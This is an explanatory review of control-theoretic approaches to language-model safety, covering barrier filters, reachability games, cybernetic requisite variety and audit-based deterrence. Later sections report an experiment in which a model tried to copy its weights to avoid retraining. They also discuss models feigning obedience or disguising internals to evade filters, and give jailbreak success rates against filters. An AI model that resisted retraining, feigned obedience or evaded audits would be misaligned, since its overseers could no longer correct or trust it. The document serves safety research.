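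In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier barrier filters let a text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. Their filter keeps the text at least a fixed distance from the threshold, and they calculate how large a disturbance the guarantee can tolerate. For example, if a classifier could be wrong by at most 0.1, a margin of 0.1 would cover the error. But a margin does not protect against a kind of harm that the classifier scores as perfectly safe.

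The largest of these experiments used a learned barrier. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, recorded the model's *hidden state*, a long list of numbers inside the network, after each token of answers already labelled safe or unsafe. They trained a small network $b$ to be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. When $b$ is negative during writing, the filter changes the hidden state as little as possible while satisfying

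$$\nabla b \cdot u + \alpha b \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the movement of the hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Since the filter acts only after the state has left the safe set, it is a means of recovery more than of prevention.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter against nine known kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. The filter cut the average success rate of these attacks on Ministral-8B from 51% to 0.8%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and cut the score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even the weaker setting cut that model's score on school mathematics problems from 25% to 13%, although the other three models' scores fell little or not at all.

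### A conversation as a game

A reply is often harmful only because of what someone does with it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl seems harmless, but the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A safe chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a game between the AI system and a virtual opponent who chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do. The value of the game is

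$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\, \min_{\pi^{H}}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the system's internal representation of the situation, $\ell$ is the margin before harm occurs, and $\pi^{AI}$ and $\pi^{H}$ are the policies of the system and the person. This is the worst-case margin that engineers compute to keep two aircraft apart. If it is negative, the system cannot rule out harm.

The safety filter checks whether a cautious fallback policy could still prevent harm after each proposed reply. If not, it replaces the reply. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the conversation starts in a state that passes this check, the system never enters one that it classifies as harmful. The result holds for any underlying language model, as long as the person behaves within the assumed limits. But the theorem defines harm by the system's own beliefs, since a chatbot may have no way to observe that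 a remark has hurt someone. If those beliefs are poor, people could come to harm even when the theorem is satisfied. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

Both authors later helped build such a filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to predict the lowest future margin after each action, adapting the discounted equation that Fisac and others had developed for reachability. In the main test, an agent read a text description of a simulated road and chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The trained model reached the goal without a crash in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had direct access to the true state. GPT-5 did so in 39.5%, but it ran with minimal reasoning and had not been trained in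 the simulator.

In a second, more informative comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a conventional filter that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash, and stops the agent if so. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation, but no more cars reached their goal than without a filter. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, since the filter detected danger too late for the policy to work. Miller and colleagues had found the same flaw in a common switching rule for aircraft.

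The new filter recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover. In a separate shopping test with a $50 budget, it succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same number as GPT-4o.

In a third test, the filter advised a simulated driver, who reached the goal in 64% of runs with the advice and 45% without it. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the filter learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capitals. The researchers had supplied the correct steering action, so the test measured only how persuasively the filter could phrase it. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that someone could use this kind of skill to manipulate people.

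### Proposals for alignment as a whole

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. He thinks the field relies too much on observations of particular models and rarely studies how safety measures interact. He proposes an *Alignment Control Stack* of ten layers. The lowest four run from hardware to the model's architecture, and the six above them cover training, the model's behaviour, its internal workings, preferences and rewards, interactions between agents, and society. Each layer has its own measurements and controls, and a fault in one affects the others. For instance, bad training data can undermine a filter on the model's output.

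His worked example links training to behaviour:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the model's weights, $u_t$ for a training update, $y_t$ for a safety score such as toxicity, $c$ for a known list of coefficients, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ for noise. Perrier applies LQG control, which estimates the weights from the score and corrects them. Doyle's counterexample showed that LQG control has no guaranteed tolerance for errors in its linear model of the system, and toxicity is certainly not a linear function of a network's weights.

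More basically, the score in this example cannot distinguish between some sets of weights. If the score is the sum of two weights, then 1 and 1 give the same score as 5 and −3, and noise in the difference between the weights accumulates without limit. The equation for the steady-state estimator therefore has no solution when independent noise affects more than one weight. Perrier calls the example a toy model. Developers can read the weights directly from the computer, but it is hard to predict from them how the model will behave.

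Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, turn instead to cybernetics, above all to Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. Variety is the logarithm of the number of states one can tell apart. If the environment has variety $V(E)$ and the regulator has variety $V(R)$, the variety left in the outcome is at least

$$V(E) - V(R).$$

With eight possible faults and two possible responses, this is $3 - 1 = 2$ bits, so at least four different outcomes remain. The law requires that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, a condition that Wang and colleagues leave out of their statement. A roof does not meet this condition because it works in all weather with only one state.

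Wang and colleagues infer from Ashby's law of requisite variety that an AI agent needs at least as much variety as its environment, both in what it can do and in what it can represent. Nobody can count the distinguishable states of the internet, so nobody can use the law to certify an agent that works there. The law does explain some failures, such as that of an agent that can edit text but can't install a missing program. Their more specific advice is based on the general idea of feedback, not on this law. They recommend making a coding agent diagnose a failed test before it edits again, and restating the original goal every 20 to 50 steps.

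*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of requisite variety to people. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Requisite variety is one of four conditions for control, along with the ability to set goals, a working feedback loop and sufficiently aligned subgoals. Under this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it. A supervisor who can only approve or reject an agent's plan has one bit of variety per decision, which is little help if the plan needs one of twenty different corrections.

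Feedback could also make self-improving AI systems less dangerous. Alignment researchers have often assumed that such a system's goals must be almost perfect at the start, because later rounds of improvement could magnify any error. If each round multiplies the deviation from the intended goals by 1.5, a 1% deviation grows to 58% after ten rounds. But if developers halve the deviation before each round, it shrinks to less than 0.1% over the same ten rounds.

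Delay can ruin this scheme. If each correction is just as large but responds to a measurement two rounds old, the deviation follows

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t - 0.75\,x_{t-2}.$$

If a deviation in goals has been 1% for a few rounds, it overshoots to almost 3% in the opposite direction after eight more, and later swings are larger. Developers could avoid the delay by pausing the system until their tests are complete, but any deviation the tests miss still grows from 1% to 58% in ten rounds. The calculation also treats the deviation as a single number, which no one has a way to measure.

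Reinforcement learning researchers have begun to complain that others are rediscovering their work, as control engineers once complained about them. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the failures of deployed agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning formalised decades ago. The two do match, since an agent receives observations and feedback and takes actions with delayed consequences. Theorems about Markov decision processes therefore apply to an agent that meets their assumptions. But many of their bounds depend on the number of states, and an agent that reads and writes text has so many states that the bounds mean little.

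### Limits of present methods

When a language model's weights are fixed, its next-token probabilities depend only on the text it is processing, so that text is a state in the exact sense. The common objection to these proposals, that a language model has no agreed state, is therefore less serious than it seems for the model alone. It is harder to answer for an agent, whose state also includes files, websites and people's intentions. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using the system's internal representation as a summary of everything it has observed. Feldbaum's dual controller also relied on a summary, an estimate and its uncertainty, but in his theory that summary provably contained all the relevant information, and there is no such proof for a learned representation.

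The old theorems also don't automatically apply to neural networks. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that control engineers analyse explicit equations, whereas a neural network represents its behaviour only implicitly, through what it has learned from data. Some AI researchers also use "stability" differently from control engineers, to mean that a model keeps working when the data change. Ullrich and colleagues want to redefine such properties for different classes of AI systems.

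Another approach is to choose a language model that suits the theory. Nosrati and colleagues point to models such as Mamba, which are based on state-space equations like those used in control engineering. Engineers can study the stability of such a model directly. Such an analysis could show that the model's internal numbers stay within bounds, but the model can still write harmful text when they do.

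The next objection is that nobody has a reliable model of the dynamics. In one respect, developers know a language model better than engineers know any aircraft, because they can run it from the same starting point as often as they like. But they lack a description simple enough to cover every possible text, and a model of the world in which an agent acts. Tran and colleagues avoid long predictions by assuming that the filter can set the hidden state's next movement and by checking again after every token, so their guarantee covers one step at a time. Pandya and colleagues need a simulator that correctly reports harm, and they acknowledge that many areas lack one.

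Computation is a third difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{150}$ possible texts of 30 tokens, so no computer can solve the optimal control problem by listing them. Perrier replies that engineers seldom need the exact optimum. In *model predictive control*, for example, the controller plans a short way ahead, takes one step and plans again. Filters can be faster still. The formula used by Tran and colleagues corrects a token in 2.4 milliseconds, while a method that searches for the correction takes 191 milliseconds.

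To run this fast, a filter can look only a short way ahead. *RBCBF* reports that filters which respond to local signals often act only after unsafe text has appeared, and may then run into the same violation again. Its method treats risk as building up along the text and goes back to an earlier point before correcting. More computing power and better approximations should reduce this problem, but they will not make exact planning feasible.

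### Limits of principle

Even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power, a guarantee about a conversation would always depend on an assumption about the person. If the child in Bajcsy and Fisac's example might do anything, even the advice to use a microwave-safe bowl is unsafe, because the child could ignore it. The designer has to exclude some behaviour, and the guarantee then doesn't cover a child who behaves that way. Better data can improve the assumption but can't remove the need for one. Robust control has the same limit, because its guarantees hold only for the set of plants the designer chose.

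Control methods are also limited by the difficulty of specifying what the system should do. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that developers cannot train a model on humanity's values because even experts do not agree on a list of them. Moral philosophers disagree about cases such as euthanasia and about the principles that would settle them. Bajcsy and Fisac offer a partial reply by separating *values*, which the system should promote, from *needs*, which it must never violate. People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that a financial assistant must not ruin its users. Designers could state such needs as explicit rules, draw them from the common sense that language models have already learned, or ask each user about matters such as allergies.

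They can also build a specification in parts. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm. Without a filter, the model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. With a single barrier the rate averaged 4.7%, and with all 14 combined it was 0.9%. Like the cost model in Safe RLHF, such a learned specification still depends on the judgements in its training data.

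Sekatskaya objects that no finite list of prohibitions can cover every new situation. This is a good argument against a complete guarantee, but incomplete rules can still be useful. The F-16's collision avoidance system enforces only one rule, which is not to hit the ground. Perrier suggests minimax methods for the related problem of systems that exploit badly written objectives. These methods protect against any error in a specified set, but not against a kind of harm that everyone overlooked, because the equations don't represent it.

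Sekatskaya's main argument is about a plant that understands its controller. She writes that a lift is safe because of how engineers built it, whereas a language model has to interpret its safety rules. If a model has goals that extend into the future, it has a reason to avoid retraining that would change them, and so a reason to appear obedient. She cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35–80% of the time when given the opportunity, compared with 0.5% in baseline scenarios without information about the new training objective. The experiment shows that this behaviour can occur under a conflict that researchers constructed, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

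A barrier filter changes tokens or hidden states directly, so it does not depend on the model following a rule. Sekatskaya replies that models will learn to disguise their internal processes as well. The *BarrierSteer* experiments offer some indirect evidence for this, although they tested an outside attacker rather than the model itself. Prompts optimised against the filtered model succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9b, compared with 0% for the nine known attacks. The result varied widely between runs, and the same kind of attack succeeded less than 2% of the time on Llama2-7B.

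She also argues that control over a more intelligent system must eventually fail, because the controller would have to anticipate every countermeasure. Game theory shows that an opponent's greater intelligence is not enough to make control fail. In a simple chess endgame with a known winning strategy, a beginner who follows it beats any grandmaster. A worst-case controller likewise needs to know the limits of what its opponent can do, but not which move the opponent will choose. However, chess has fixed rules, whereas nobody can list everything a highly capable AI system could do with internet access, and a worst-case guarantee does not cover actions missing from that list.

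In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, the opponent is the person. Their theorem holds whatever reply the underlying model proposes, even a malicious one, but the filter relies on the system's own representation of the conversation. If the model could distort that representation, the filter would check the wrong state. They therefore require a secure filter that nobody can alter without authorisation. An alternative is to give the system an incentive to accept correction, as in the off-switch game.

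Perrier's game-theoretic proposal fits Sekatskaya's problem better, because each AI system has its own objective. He looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy, and suggests adjusting the payoffs until cooperation is an equilibrium. In an invented example, a system gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if developers catch it, so violations have a negative expected payoff once the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. If an audit has a 50% chance of recognising a violation, developers need to audit just over 20% of tasks to deter violations. If the chance is only 5%, auditing every task is not enough.

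Sekatskaya also wants a stable equilibrium, which she calls a Synthetic Social Contract, but she would base it on mutual benefit instead of the threat of retraining or deletion. Mutual benefit would reduce what a system gains by cheating, so weaker audits might be enough. People would still need some audits to check whether the system was keeping its side of the contract.
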